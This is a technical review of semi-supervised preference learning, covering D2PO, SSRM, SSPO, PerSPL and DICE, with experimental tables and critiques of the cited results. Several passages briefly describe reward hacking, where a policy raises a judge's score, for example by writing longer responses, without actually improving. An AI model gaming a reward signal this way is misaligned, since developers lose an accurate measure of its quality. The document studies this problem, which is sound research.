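| 16 | 64,000 | 2.1 |

Reusing the gold labels for up to four passes helped, but more passes did harm. At 16 passes, the policy had as many training examples as D2PO gets from its silver labels, and training failed. Mixing older gold pairs into later batches didn't help, with rewards between 11.2 and 14.5. Singhal and colleagues used four passes, the best setting, for the gold-only method in their main comparison, so the comparison was fair to that method.

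This suggests that much of the value of silver labels comes from adding new pairs to the training data. A policy can learn only a limited amount from the same 4,000 comparisons before it starts fitting their accidental details. A judge lets it train on 64,000 different comparisons, although some of the labels are wrong.

As an example of the saving, Singhal and colleagues write that D2PO reaches a reward of about 35 on Word Collector with 100 gold labels, while the gold-only method needs 300. This can't be right, because the maximum reward on Word Collector is 30 and the best gold-only run ended at 16.2. The figures would fit Unique Nouns, where rewards above 30 are common, so Singhal and colleagues probably named the wrong task. They have released their code and synthetic datasets, so another team could check by repeating the run. If the example does come from Unique Nouns, the threefold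 saving applies to the task they describe as the easiest to optimise.

The example also leaves out the 1,600 starting labels. Including them brings the totals to 1,700 and 1,900, a saving of about 11%. Singhal and colleagues say that starting from these labels did not change how the methods compared. If so, a developer might be able to skip most of them and keep more of the threefold saving, but the published comparison includes them.

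On the Word Collector task, the choice of pairs to label mattered more than the number of labels. In a separate experiment, Singhal and colleagues collected 50,000 gold labels before training and used them to train a static judge. DPO on that judge's labels reached 7.8. The gold-only method, which uses no judge, reached 16.2 with 5,600 gold labels, 4,000 of them collected on fresh pairs during training.

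### The chat test

The synthetic tasks use very small policies and artificial rewards, so the chat task is the better guide to practice. Its policy was a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. With GPT-4 as the gold source, 500 labels cost $60, or 12 cents each. Within that budget, D2PO reached a higher gold reward than the other methods. It also did better than the gold-only method when Eurus was the gold source. Singhal and colleagues call these results initial evidence.

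They also tested the trained policies on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares a model's responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo and corrects for length. Singhal and colleagues report these win rates:

| Method | Gold source | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | None | 7.34 |
| DPO with a static judge | Starting labels only | 8.10 |
| Gold-only online DPO | GPT-4 | 6.37 |
| D2PO | GPT-4 | 8.26 |
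| Gold-only online DPO | Eurus | 10.43 |
| D2PO | Eurus | 6.34 |

Two of the five trained policies scored about one percentage point below the starting policy, although the paper concludes that performance "at least does not degrade". AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so chance could explain drops of that size.

Whether D2PO beat the gold-only method depended on the gold source. With GPT-4's labels, it won by 1.9 points on AlpacaEval. With labels from Eurus, it lost by 4.1 points, even though it had earned more reward from Eurus during training. Singhal and colleagues suggest that Eurus and AlpacaEval reward different things. If so, the loss came from the choice of gold source rather than from a failure of D2PO. Silver labels help a policy learn the gold source's preferences with fewer gold labels, including any preferences the developer would not want it to learn.

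No people supplied labels in any of these experiments. The synthetic tasks use formulas that label consistently, so a judge can learn something reliable from two new labels. Two labels from people would be much less reliable, since even experts often disagree. Human labels also tend to arrive in weekly batches, while Word Collector needs 2,000 separate purchases of two labels each. The GPT-4 run was closer to what a vendor could deliver, with 500 labels bought in five batches of 100. Singhal and colleagues got similar results on the chat task with batches of ten, so smaller batches may not be essential.

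### What happens to the judge as the policy changes

Singhal and colleagues think D2PO works because the judge stays accurate as the policy changes. To test this, they measured how often a judge agreed with the gold source on pairs from the current policy, leaving out ties. A static judge generally became less accurate as training went on, even though it had been trained on 50,000 gold labels. The fall was largest on Word Collector and Math Expressions, and at some points accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

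The D2PO judge learned from far fewer labels, but its accuracy stayed above chance and sometimes rose. The judge that D2PO started with was generally less accurate than the updated one. When Eurus supplied the gold labels, updating the judge helped early in training, but by less than on the synthetic tasks.

A static judge can be useful even if its accuracy falls to 50% late in training. The judge trained on 50,000 labels produced better policies than offline DPO on all four synthetic tasks. Presumably its labels were good enough to improve the policy early on and added little later.

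D2PO can also work with a judge that isn't very accurate. In a small follow-up test, Singhal and colleagues took pairs from the first sixteenth of training, gave a judge gold labels for 5 or 50 of them, and tested it on 250 others. On Word Collector, its accuracy was 60% before the new labels, 61% after five and 62% after 50. Chance could easily explain differences this small with 250 test pairs. But five labels raised accuracy from 48% to about 56% on Unique Nouns, and from 43% to 57% on Contrastive Distillation. Five labels are too few to teach a judge much that is new. More likely, the judge had learned a rule that favored the worse of the policy's new responses, and the labels reversed it.

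By the formula $n(2q-1)^2$ from the theory section, 64,000 silver labels with 60% accuracy are equivalent to about 2,560 clean ones. That is fewer than the 4,000 gold labels in the Word Collector loop, but still a useful addition at no extra labelling cost.

Later studies also find that a judge's accuracy on the policy's own responses matters a lot. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), judges that were accurate on other models' responses but inaccurate on the policy's own responses trained the policy poorly. They also tended to cause reward hacking, in which the policy raises the judge's score without getting better. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports that accuracy on the training prompts was a much better guide to which judge would produce the best policy than accuracy on RewardBench 2, a public test set. Judges with higher accuracy on RewardBench 2 tended to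 produce worse policies.

Researchers were already retraining the judge during policy training in 2022. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025), which updates the policy and the judge together, notes that Ouyang and colleagues had people label responses from their best current policy that year and trained a new judge on the results. Researchers have since used the same loop to train other kinds of model. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), the model being trained writes critiques, and a second model scores them. At each step, the second model first trains on the part of the data that has human feedback and then scores the critiques for the rest.

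Developers may get some of the benefit without buying new labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method that retrains the judge on its original labels during training, but gives more weight to responses that the current policy is likely to write. This improved policies on summarisation and chat. The developer needs to know how likely the starting policy was to write each response, so the method does not work with pairs from an unknown model. It also does little for kinds of response missing from the old data. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) instead keeps adapting the judge to the policy's latest responses during PPO. The policy learned faster than with a static judge and did better on a separate test set.

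A static judge doesn't always fail. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a judge to estimate the probability that each answer from a policy with 1.7 billion parameters was correct, and compared these estimates with an answer key for all 25,600 answers the policy wrote over 100 training steps. The judge's average estimate stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy throughout, so the policy never learned to exploit its errors. But 100 steps is a short run, and a correct answer is easier to define than a good chat response, so a static judge for chat may not be as reliable.

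### When the policy judges itself

A policy trained with DPO can also score responses, so a developer could skip the separate judge. Singhal and colleagues tested this by running D2PO with three kinds of judge: the standard judge, trained with the Bradley-Terry loss; a separate copy of the starting model, trained with DPO on gold labels only; and the policy itself, which trains on both gold and silver labels.

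The two separate judges led to similar results. When the policy was its own judge, training failed on Unique Nouns and Math Expressions and went badly on Word Collector. Singhal and colleagues suggest that wrong silver labels damaged the policy's ability to judge, so it then produced more wrong labels. Since a separate judge trained with DPO did not have this problem, the damage probably came from training on silver labels rather than from how DPO computes scores.

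On Contrastive Distillation, however, the policy was the best of the three judges. This may be because the reward on that task is a difference between two log-probabilities, which is also how a DPO-trained policy scores responses, so the policy only has to learn the right values. Even on this task, training failed when gold labels made up a smaller share of the labels.

Self-judging can work in chat. Chen and colleagues, whose length penalty appears in the theory section, raised length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by more than 8% with policies that labelled their own responses. However, Singhal and colleagues' results suggest that a separate judge is safer when gold labels are scarce.

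A more recent experiment supports keeping the judge separate from the policy. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) used a reward model based on Mistral 7B as the gold source and trained Pythia policies with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. They trained a judge once from the same starting model as the policy, then used it to label the policy's new responses in three rounds of DPO. This beat offline DPO on the same gold labels at both sizes. The separate judge judged newly generated responses more accurately than the DPO-trained policy did, and its probabilities were closer to the true ones.

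Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the separate judge explains much of the gain. The experiment doesn't fully show this, because the winning method also trained on fresh responses. Their second method provides better evidence because it generates no new responses. It trains a judge on the gold pairs, then trains the policy on the same pairs, using both the judge's probabilities and the original labels. A pair with nearly even probabilities from the judge then has less effect than a clear one.

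This method did about as well as the three rounds of DPO on chat benchmarks and took about 42% less training time, so it could give developers some of the benefit of a judge with less training. The judge can come from a different family of models, though, so some or all of the gain may come from knowledge it acquired in its own pretraining rather than from separating the two roles.

### Does DPO use silver labels better than PPO?

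Singhal and colleagues also claim that silver labels work better with DPO than with PPO. Their evidence comes from the experiment with 50,000 gold labels collected before training. Each figure is the final gold reward, and higher is better:

| Method | Unique Nouns | Word Collector | Contrastive Distillation | Math Expressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 12 | 6.9 | 0.08 | −17.1 |
| PPO with a static judge | 24.9 | 6.7 | −0.20 | −13.2 |
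| DPO with a static judge | 33.2 | 7.8 | 0.22 | −3.5 |

DPO with a static judge performed best on every task. PPO used the same judge and also trained on fresh responses, but it did worse than offline DPO on two of the four tasks. This may be because PPO makes a large update towards any response that the judge badly overrates, while DPO uses only which response the judge scored higher. PPO is also harder to tune, so its results may partly reflect less suitable settings. Singhal and colleagues found DPO more stable and used it for the rest of their experiments.

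DPO had a much smaller advantage in later experiments with a larger model. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO with GRPO, a newer relative of PPO. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and rewards each one according to how far its score is above the group's average. The experiments started from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and used a fixed public judge of the same size for chat. For maths, a program checked the final answers, so the scores contained no errors from a learned judge.

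They also varied how often the model that writes the training responses received the policy's latest parameters. In offline training, the starting model wrote all the responses. In online training, the response-writing model was up to date at every step, and in semi-online training it updated at intervals. GPT-4o evaluated the chat responses:

| Method | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | Arena-Hard score | Math500 accuracy (%) |
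|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 32.0 | 27.8 | 47.4 |
| Offline DPO | 39.4 | 38.2 | 53.7 |
| Semi-online DPO, updated every 10 steps | 61.1 | 43.0 | 57.2 |
| Online DPO | 62.8 | 50.4 | 58.7 |
| GRPO | 59.1 | 54.3 | 58.1 |

Online DPO and GRPO performed similarly. Online DPO was ahead on AlpacaEval and GRPO on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, while the difference in maths was small enough to be chance. When an older version of GPT-4 was the evaluator, online DPO led on both chat benchmarks. Whatever limited PPO in the D2PO experiments doesn't seem to affect every method that trains on a judge's scores.

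Lanchantin and colleagues also found DPO less stable than Singhal and colleagues did. Their runs often diverged suddenly until they changed an optimiser setting. Semi-online DPO with updates every 100 steps was too unstable to use for chat, although it worked well for maths.

The gap between offline and online training is much larger than the gap between algorithms. Offline and online DPO both used silver labels from the same judge in this study, and the main difference is that online DPO applied them to fresh responses. On AlpacaEval, the gain over the starting model was 7 points with old responses and 31 with fresh ones. A developer who already has a judge would therefore probably gain more from regenerating the responses than from choosing between DPO and GRPO. Updating every ten steps gave most of the benefit and lets the developer generate responses in parallel with training.

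Some of the chat gain may come from exploiting the judge. Responses generally grew longer during online training because the judge favoured longer responses. To account for this, Lanchantin and colleagues chose the version of each policy with the best length-corrected score, and AlpacaEval applies a separate length correction.

Online DPO on chat prompts alone also reduced accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on chat and maths together raised accuracy to 57.3% and gave an AlpacaEval win rate of 65.6%, slightly higher than with chat alone. Silver labels on one kind of prompt can therefore damage other abilities, and developers need separate tests to detect the damage.

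### Does the gap shrink in larger models?

If larger policies learned as much from old responses as from fresh ones, developers could avoid generating new responses during training. Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) report results in *Aletheia* that seem to point this way. They trained judges to pick the one fully correct program from a list of two to five, using a training signal that came from running the programs. On average, judges trained on fresh responses with online GRPO picked the right program more often than those trained on old responses with offline DPO, but the gap shrank from 23.3 percentage points at 1.5 billion parameters to 6.7 at 14 billion.

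Much of that narrowing may have little to do with fresh responses, because the large gap at 1.5 billion parameters seems to come mostly from the DPO model failing to finish its answers properly. That model gave a readable final answer only 43% of the time, and every unreadable answer counted as wrong. Its overall score was about 21%, below the 32% expected from guessing. About 49% of its readable answers were correct, compared with an overall score of 44% for the GRPO model. The readable answers may have come from easier lists, so this doesn't mean that DPO was better.

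The comparison also changes both the algorithm and the freshness of the responses. Venkatkrishna and colleagues tested a semi-online version of GRPO as well, which makes several updates on each batch of responses before generating more. It scored below fully online GRPO by 5.4 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 9.6 at 7 billion and 5.3 at 14 billion. With the algorithm held fixed, there is no sign that the gap shrinks with model size.

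These results also disagree with Lanchantin and colleagues' finding that semi-online training is nearly as good as online training. Venkatkrishna and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in the models and in the version of GRPO. Their models write long chains of reasoning before answering, while the Llama model does not. Compute might still determine which method is used in practice, because at 14 billion parameters a step of offline DPO took about a fifth as much compute as a step of online GRPO.

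*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compares offline DPO with online GRPO over a similar range of sizes, but Li did not run GRPO at 3 or 7 billion parameters. Li trained Qwen 2.5 models on school maths problems with known answers. At 0.5 billion parameters, DPO was 1.5 points ahead. At 1.5 billion, GRPO led by 8.9 points, solving 58.0% of problems to DPO's 49.1%. GRPO did better relative to DPO at the larger size, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

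The advantage at 1.5 billion parameters was also narrow. On harder competition problems, the best and worst of five training methods differed by only about half a point. Li suggests that the choice of algorithm mainly affected whether the models formatted their answers as expected. The choice of DPO variant mattered even less, as none of the 19 alternatives Li tested, including versions designed for noisy labels, was significantly better than ordinary DPO.

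The studies by Li and by Venkatkrishna's team both used rewards that are always correct, so neither shows how a judge's mistakes affect policies of different sizes. In comparisons that did train policies on a judge's labels, Zhang and colleagues found that fresh responses helped at both 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. Lanchantin and colleagues trained the largest policy in these comparisons, with 8 billion parameters, and online DPO still beat offline DPO by 23 points on AlpacaEval.

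## Experiments with hidden labels: learning from a model's own confident guesses

D2PO's judge never trains on its own silver labels, because that could reinforce its mistakes. Other researchers do train judges on their own labels, and they usually test the method on a fully labelled dataset. They keep the gold labels on a small part of it, hide the others, and have the model guess them. For comparison, they train one model on the small gold part alone and another on all the true labels. If the small part gives a score of 60, all the true labels give 80, and the model's own guesses give 75, the guesses have recovered three quarters of the gain from the hidden labels.

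### Why a judge gains little from all its guesses

Suppose a judge gives a probability of 0.55 that the first of two responses would win. Its hard silver label names the first response as the winner, and training on that label pushes the two scores further apart with a strength of $1-0.55=0.45$. For a pair at 0.97, the strength is only 0.03. In both cases the label agrees with the judge's own prediction, so training makes the judge more certain but does not push it to change its answer. If the silver label recorded the probability of 0.55 instead of a winner, training would initially not push the scores in either direction.

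He and colleagues cite a textbook on semi-supervised learning for the claim that a model trained on all its own labels performs exactly as it did before. That claim is probably a little too strong for a neural network, because an update on one pair also changes the scores of others. But the largest updates come from the pairs the judge is least sure about, and at a probability of 0.55 nearly half of the labels are wrong.

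A confidence threshold removes those pairs. With a threshold of 0.8, the judge keeps a silver label only if it gives the winner a probability of at least 0.8. This works best if the judge is calibrated, which means its probabilities match how often it is right. When a calibrated judge gives the winner a probability of 0.8, its label agrees with the gold source 80% of the time, so on average at most 20% of the labels it keeps are wrong.

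A judge can learn something new from labels it was already confident about. Suppose it has learned from gold labels that correct answers to simple sums beat wrong ones. Among the new pairs that it labels confidently, the winners may also tend to show their working. By training on these pairs, the judge can learn to associate shown working with good answers, and then use this on harder sums that it can't check. If the confident winners also happen to be longer, it may learn to favour length in the same way. The confidence threshold lowers the share of wrong labels but doesn't separate useful patterns from accidental ones.

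### Simulated robots

*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) was an early use of this filter in preference learning. It trained a judge to compare two short clips of a simulated robot's movement, with gold labels from a script that had access to the task's true reward. Each training step included four unlabelled pairs for every labelled one, but the judge trained on its own label only where its confidence was above 0.99, or 0.999 on some tasks. *SURF* also trimmed the clips at random, assuming that a small trim would not change which clip was better.

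On a task where a robot arm had to open a window, a policy trained with 400 gold labels did as well as one trained directly on the true reward. In an earlier study, the underlying method, without silver labels or trimming, had needed 2,500 gold labels. On a walking task with 100 gold labels, silver labels alone improved the policy considerably, and trimming improved it further. The advantage over the underlying method was largest with the fewest gold labels, 50 and 100.

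This was not strictly a hidden-label experiment, because the unlabelled pairs came from the robot's own experience and the judge kept receiving gold labels as the policy improved. Like D2PO's judge, it could therefore stay accurate as the policy changed, which may explain part of the success.

Thresholds of 0.97 and above worked well on the walking task, while 0.95 did worse. Park and colleagues point out that 0.95 is a common choice in image classification, where a model usually has many more than two options. With only two options, guessing gives a probability of 0.5, so the same threshold is less demanding.

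Thresholds this high suit a perfectly consistent script but would make little sense for human preferences. Suppose that about 83% of experts prefer the same option in each pair, which would fit the expert agreement reported in the first section. Even a judge that perfectly estimated how likely a randomly chosen expert was to prefer each option would then never give a probability above 0.83. A threshold of 0.99 would discard every label, and a threshold of 0.8 would keep them all. The right threshold therefore depends on how consistent the gold source is, so a developer can't simply copy one from another task.

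### How much of the hidden labels' value a judge can recover

He et al. used a confidence threshold of 0.8 for language in SSRM, the self-training method from the first section. In each round, the latest judge relabels the pairs with hidden labels from scratch. He et al. ran three rounds on a mixture of eight public datasets with about 700,000 pairs.

They also tried PairRM, a small judge with 0.4 billion parameters that its developers had already trained on preferences. They gave it no gold labels and a different dataset of 990,000 pairs. The scores are average accuracy over four categories of RewardBench:

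| Judge | Gold labels used | Before silver labels (%) | After three rounds (%) | With all true labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 43,750 | 68.83 | 84.19 | 86.21 |
| Gemma-2B | 175,000 | 52.44 | 62.54 | 65.76 |
| PairRM | 0 | 58.03 | 70.12 | Not reported |

Llama-3-8B recovered about 88% of the gap with one sixteenth of the gold labels, and Gemma-2B recovered about 76% with a quarter of them. These are large gains for no extra labelling cost, but 43,750 gold labels is still about eleven times as many as the largest D2PO loop used.

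The choice of one sixteenth also matters. He and colleagues explain that when they gave Llama-3-8B a quarter of the labels, it had little left to gain from the unlabelled pairs. Silver labels seem to help most when the judge has enough gold labels to make useful first guesses, but not so many that its guesses add nothing.

With Gemma-2B as the judge, the filter kept silver labels for about 135,000 of the roughly 525,000 hidden pairs in the first round and about 230,000 in each of the next two. After training on the gold part of the data, the judge was unsure about many hidden pairs, and its probabilities were generally too close to 0.5. Filtering on such probabilities discards labels that are accurate enough to keep. After three rounds, the judge's probabilities matched the true frequencies much more closely.

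This improvement in calibration may not carry over to other judges. Training on hard labels pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1, which improves calibration if the judge is underconfident but worsens it if the judge is overconfident. A developer can find out which kind of judge they have only by checking its probabilities against held-out gold labels.

The change in accuracy also varied widely between categories. PairRM's average rose by 12 points, entirely because its accuracy on safety rose from 39.80% to 88.91%. Its average across the other three categories fell slightly, and its accuracy on Chat Hard, where the better response is often the simpler one, fell from 53.29% to 42.98%.

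He and colleagues suggest that PairRM had been trained on too little safety data and that the unlabelled pairs made up for this. But an unlabelled pair doesn't show which response people consider safer. PairRM must have generalised from something it had learned elsewhere, and the result happened to match the benchmark's safety labels. The same process could have lowered its safety accuracy, as it lowered its accuracy on Chat Hard.

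Silver labels aren't always the cause of such falls. Gemma-2B's accuracy on Chat Hard fell from 50.00% before any preference training to 35.65% at the end, but it had already fallen to 35.96% after training on the gold part. Training with all the true labels only brought it to 37.50%, so the problem was probably the gold data or the model's small size.

Nearly all of this evidence is about judges, but He and colleagues also ran one small test on policies. They used DPO to train a version of Gemma-2B that had not learned to follow instructions, once with labels from the judge before the silver rounds and once with labels from the judge after them. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of 10, the policy scored 1.41 before training, 1.76 with the earlier judge's labels and 2.29 with the later judge's. The better judge produced the better policy, but all three scores are very low. The test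 didn't include a policy trained on all the true labels, so it doesn't show whether the 76% recovery carries over from judge to policy.

### Labelling single responses

SSRM needs two responses to every prompt. Developers often have a lot of data with only one, such as the questions and answers they collected for earlier training. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, propose a method called SSPO that labels each of these answers as good or bad and trains the policy on the labels directly. There is no separate judge. The policy scores each answer by how likely it finds the text, averaged over the answer's tokens:

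$$r(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens. To turn scores into labels, SSPO needs a threshold $\delta$, which it estimates from the gold pairs. It draws one smooth curve $p_w$ for the distribution of the winners' scores and another curve $p_l$ for the losers' scores, then chooses the threshold that would misclassify the fewest responses:

$$\hat\delta = \arg\min_\delta \left[ P(\text{good})\int_{-\infty}^{\delta} p_w(r)\,dr + P(\text{bad})\int_{\delta}^{\infty} p_l(r)\,dr \right]$$

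The first integral is the share of winners that fall below the threshold, and the second is the share of losers above it. $P(\text{good})$ is the developer's guess at the share of good answers in the unlabelled data, normally one half. If it is one half and the two curves have the same symmetric shape, the threshold lies halfway between their averages. Because the scores shift during training, SSPO estimates a new threshold from each batch and averages it with earlier ones.

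Early in training, the policy's scores hardly separate good answers from bad ones, so SSPO begins with the gold pairs and gradually gives the silver labels more weight. At step $t$, the total loss is

$$\gamma_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{gold}} + (1-\gamma_t)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{silver}}, \qquad \gamma_t = \max\left(\frac{n_L}{n_L+n_U},\; e^{-\lambda t}\right)$$

where $n_L$ is the number of gold pairs, $n_U$ is the number of unlabelled answers and $\lambda$ sets the speed of the change. With 611 gold pairs and 20,786 unlabelled answers, the weight on gold labels starts near 1 and can fall to about 0.03.

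SSPO has no confidence filter, so even an answer that scores just above the threshold counts as good. Lee and colleagues write that answers far above the threshold receive a strong push, but their gradient formula implies the opposite. For an answer labelled good, the push is proportional to $\sigma(\hat\delta - r)$, which is largest at the threshold and shrinks as the score rises. The least certain labels therefore have the most influence, which SSRM's filter is meant to prevent.

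Lee's team took either 1% or 10% of the gold pairs in UltraFeedback, which is 611 or 6,113 pairs. The unlabelled answers came from UltraChat, a separate set of conversations, so this is a looser version of the hidden-label design. These are the policies' length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in percent:

| Method | Mistral 7B, 1% | Mistral 7B, 10% | Llama 3 8B, 1% | Llama 3 8B, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
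| DPO | 17.0 | 18.0 | 12.1 | 13.0 |
| KTO, a DPO variant inspired by behavioural economics | 16.4 | 18.8 | 14.4 | 16.7 |
| SSRM | 14.9 | 16.2 | 14.9 | 15.1 |
| SPA, which has the policy label its own responses | 18.2 | 19.1 | 13.4 | 14.5 |
| SSPO | 26.7 | 30.0 | 14.8 | 20.7 |

On Mistral, SSPO with 1% of the gold pairs easily beat every other method with 10%. On Llama 3, SSPO with 1% of the pairs was level with SSRM, but it scored below both SSRM and KTO when they had 10%. SSPO and DPO had nearly the same MT-Bench scores on both models.

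Accurate silver labels may not be the main explanation for the large Mistral result. DPO and KTO trained only on UltraFeedback, while SSPO also trained on more than 20,000 UltraChat answers, which are often detailed and well organised. When a user asks how to sew on a button in one of the paper's examples, SSPO's policy replies with numbered steps much like those in a similar UltraChat answer, while the KTO policy writes two vague sentences. SSPO's policy could have learned this style from the UltraChat answers themselves.

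Changing the assumed share of good answers also had a fairly small effect. With SSPO and 10% of the gold pairs, Mistral's win rate was 30.0% when the assumed share was 50%, 25.6% when it was 10%, and 25.7% when it was 90%. These shares can't all be close to the true one, yet every run beat the best competing method by at least 6 points. Lee and colleagues interpret this as robustness. It also suggests that much of the gain doesn't depend on labelling the answers correctly. Training on the same answers with random labels would show how much of the gain remains without correct labels.

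Their toy experiment has a similarly puzzling result. A small model learned to prefer the shortest word in a list over the longest, from a few gold pairs and 1,000 unlabelled examples. In one version, the team swapped the winner and loser in half the gold pairs, so the labels carried no information about which kind of word was better. SSPO still reached 75.7% accuracy with ten gold pairs, falling to 56.3% with 100. Something other than the gold labels must have produced the higher figure. Short words tend to be common, so the model may have scored them higher before any preference training, and SSPO may then have strengthened this tendency.

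Varying the weight on silver labels during training made little difference. On Mistral, giving gold and silver labels equal weight throughout lowered the score by 0.7 points with either gold budget.

### A guarantee for nearly perfect judges

Lee and colleagues support SSPO with a theorem about when a single threshold can separate good responses from bad ones. Let the winners' scores have mean $\mu_w$ and the losers' scores a lower mean $\mu_l$. Both distributions must have thin tails, with spreads of at most $\sigma_w$ and $\sigma_l$. The threshold lies a distance $t_1$ above the losers' mean and $t_2$ below the winners' mean. If

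$$n_L\left(e^{-t_1^2/2\sigma_l^2} + e^{-t_2^2/2\sigma_w^2}\right) \le \alpha$$

then, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, every losing response among the $n_L$ gold pairs scores below the threshold and every winning response scores above it.

The proof is sound, but the condition is extremely demanding. Take 611 pairs, equal spreads $\sigma$ and a failure rate $\alpha$ of 5%, and put the threshold halfway between the means, so that $t_1 = t_2 = t$. Then

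$$t = \sigma\sqrt{2\ln\frac{2 \times 611}{0.05}} \approx 4.5\,\sigma$$

so the two means must be about 9 standard deviations apart. The general bound is not much too strict, because an exact calculation for normally distributed scores still gives about 8.

If a judge picks the right response in 75% of pairs and its scores are normal and independent, the means for winners and losers are only about 0.95 standard deviations apart. This comes from setting the chance that a winner outscores a loser, $\Phi\big((\mu_w-\mu_l)/(\sigma\sqrt2)\big)$, to 0.75, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The best threshold would then mislabel about 32% of single responses. With means 9 standard deviations apart, the judge would put the wrong response first in only about one in ten billion pairs, so a theorem about its labels would be of little use to a developer.

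The theorem also covers only the gold pairs, for which the developer already has labels, so it doesn't show how well the threshold works on new answers, especially those from another dataset. Lee and colleagues describe the theorem as a conceptual foundation for cases where the policy has already learned to separate responses by a wide margin. In practice, SSPO estimates the threshold without using the theorem, so this weakness doesn't affect the experimental results.

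### Making scores comparable between prompts

The 32% figure is probably too low, because scores for the same prompt are not independent. Every answer to one prompt may be more predictable to the policy than any answer to another prompt. This difference doesn't matter when a judge compares two answers to the same prompt, but it adds errors when one threshold applies to all prompts.

In *PerSPL*, Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain this with a small example. A judge scores the winner and loser 101 and 100 for one prompt, and 1 and 0 for another. It orders both pairs correctly, but the first prompt's loser scores far above the second prompt's winner, so no single threshold separates the winners from the losers. The Bradley-Terry loss does not prevent this because it depends only on the score difference within each pair.

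Their remedy is an extra penalty on each gold pair:

$$\left(\frac{r^+ + r^-}{2}\right)^2$$

where $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the scores of the winner and the loser. This pulls the average of the two scores towards zero. Centring both pairs in the example gives scores of 0.5 and −0.5 each time, and a threshold of zero then works for both.

PerSPL trains judges that predict what particular users prefer. After centring the scores, it calibrates them separately for each user by fitting an isotonic regression, a curve that never decreases, to the scores of the winners and losers in that user's gold pairs. The curve converts a score into an estimated probability that the user would count the response as a winner. With a confidence threshold of 0.8, PerSPL labels a response good for that user if the probability is above 0.8 and bad if it is below 0.2, and drops it otherwise. It then retrains the judge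 from scratch on the gold and silver labels, and repeats the process.

Xu and colleagues tested the centring penalty and the silver labels separately on two datasets. HelpSteer2 has simulated users, whom the team built from human ratings, and Reddit TLDR has real people's preferences between summaries. The figures are accuracy on new pairs for users in the training data, in percent:

| Training | HelpSteer2, similar users | HelpSteer2, more varied users | Reddit, 100 labels per user | Reddit, 150 labels per user |
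|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold labels only | 70.9 | 65.4 | 69.5 | 69.0 |
| Gold labels with centring | 70.9 | 65.5 | 69.4 | 69.1 |
| Gold and silver labels, no centring | 66.5 | 62.5 | 63.7 | 62.5 |
| Gold and silver labels with centring | 71.6 | 66.0 | 70.7 | 70.9 |

Silver labels lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.5 points without centring and raised it by 0.5 to 1.8 points with centring. Centring had almost no effect on its own, so it seems to work by making the silver labels usable. A confidence filter was used in both cases, but it did not prevent the drop in accuracy because the judge could be confident about scores that were not comparable.

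The explanation is less certain than the result. On HelpSteer2, centring raised the accuracy of the most confident tenth of silver labels by about 2 points. On Reddit, centring did not clearly improve the labels, even though adding them produced a larger gain than on HelpSteer2.

The method also worked for real chatbot users with very few gold labels. With 25 gold comparisons from each user in the training data, PerSPL reached 83.0% accuracy on a dataset from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, while the best competing method reached 81.3%. With 12 comparisons from each new user, the figures were 81.0% and 78.4%. There were only 38 users in all. As in the SSRM experiments, Xu and colleagues tested judges but did not train a policy on the labels.

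### When the policy labels its own pairs

SSPO's policy acts as its own judge. This approach worked badly in D2PO, apparently because wrong silver labels made the policy a worse judge. Chen and colleagues had much better results with their self-labelling method, DICE, which raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 8.02 percentage points for a policy built on Mistral 7B and 9.35 points for one built on Llama 3 8B.

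DICE starts from a policy already trained with DPO on gold pairs. In each round, it scores the latest policy's responses by how much their probability rose in the previous round of training. It then runs DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, with the length penalty and the original gold pairs mentioned in the theory section. From the second round on, the scores come partly from training on silver labels, which is the same loop that failed in D2PO.

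Several differences could explain why the loop held up better, and the most important may be the starting point. DICE's policies had 7 or 8 billion parameters and had already trained on UltraFeedback, so their first labels were probably fairly good. Most of the failures in D2PO involved models with 125 million parameters that had to learn an artificial rule, such as counting nouns, from a small number of gold labels.

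Another difference is that DICE labels a whole dataset with a fixed scoring rule before it updates the policy, so a bad update can't affect the labels until the next round. In D2PO, the policy labelled a new batch of 32 pairs after every update, so errors could build up over hundreds of rounds.

DICE pairs the best and worst of several responses, which also acts as a rough confidence filter. Their scores usually differ more than those of two random responses, so the label is more likely to be right. D2PO's loop labels every pair, even when the scores are close.

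Finally, old gold pairs help correct the policy during each round. Chen and colleagues sampled these from about 10,000 pairs that the policy had already trained on, so they needed no new labels. The D2PO experiments suggest that gold labels matter, because training failed when their share was too small, even on the task best suited to self-judging.

The two sets of experiments differ in all these ways at once, so it is unclear which difference mattered. SPA's policy also labels its own responses over several rounds, but in the comparison by Lee and colleagues (see the table above) it started with only 611 or 6,113 gold pairs. SPA beat DPO by 1.1 to 1.5 points, much less than DICE gained. This fits the idea that self-labelling works better after a policy has learned from plenty of gold labels, although SPA was a competing method in that comparison and may not have had its best settings.

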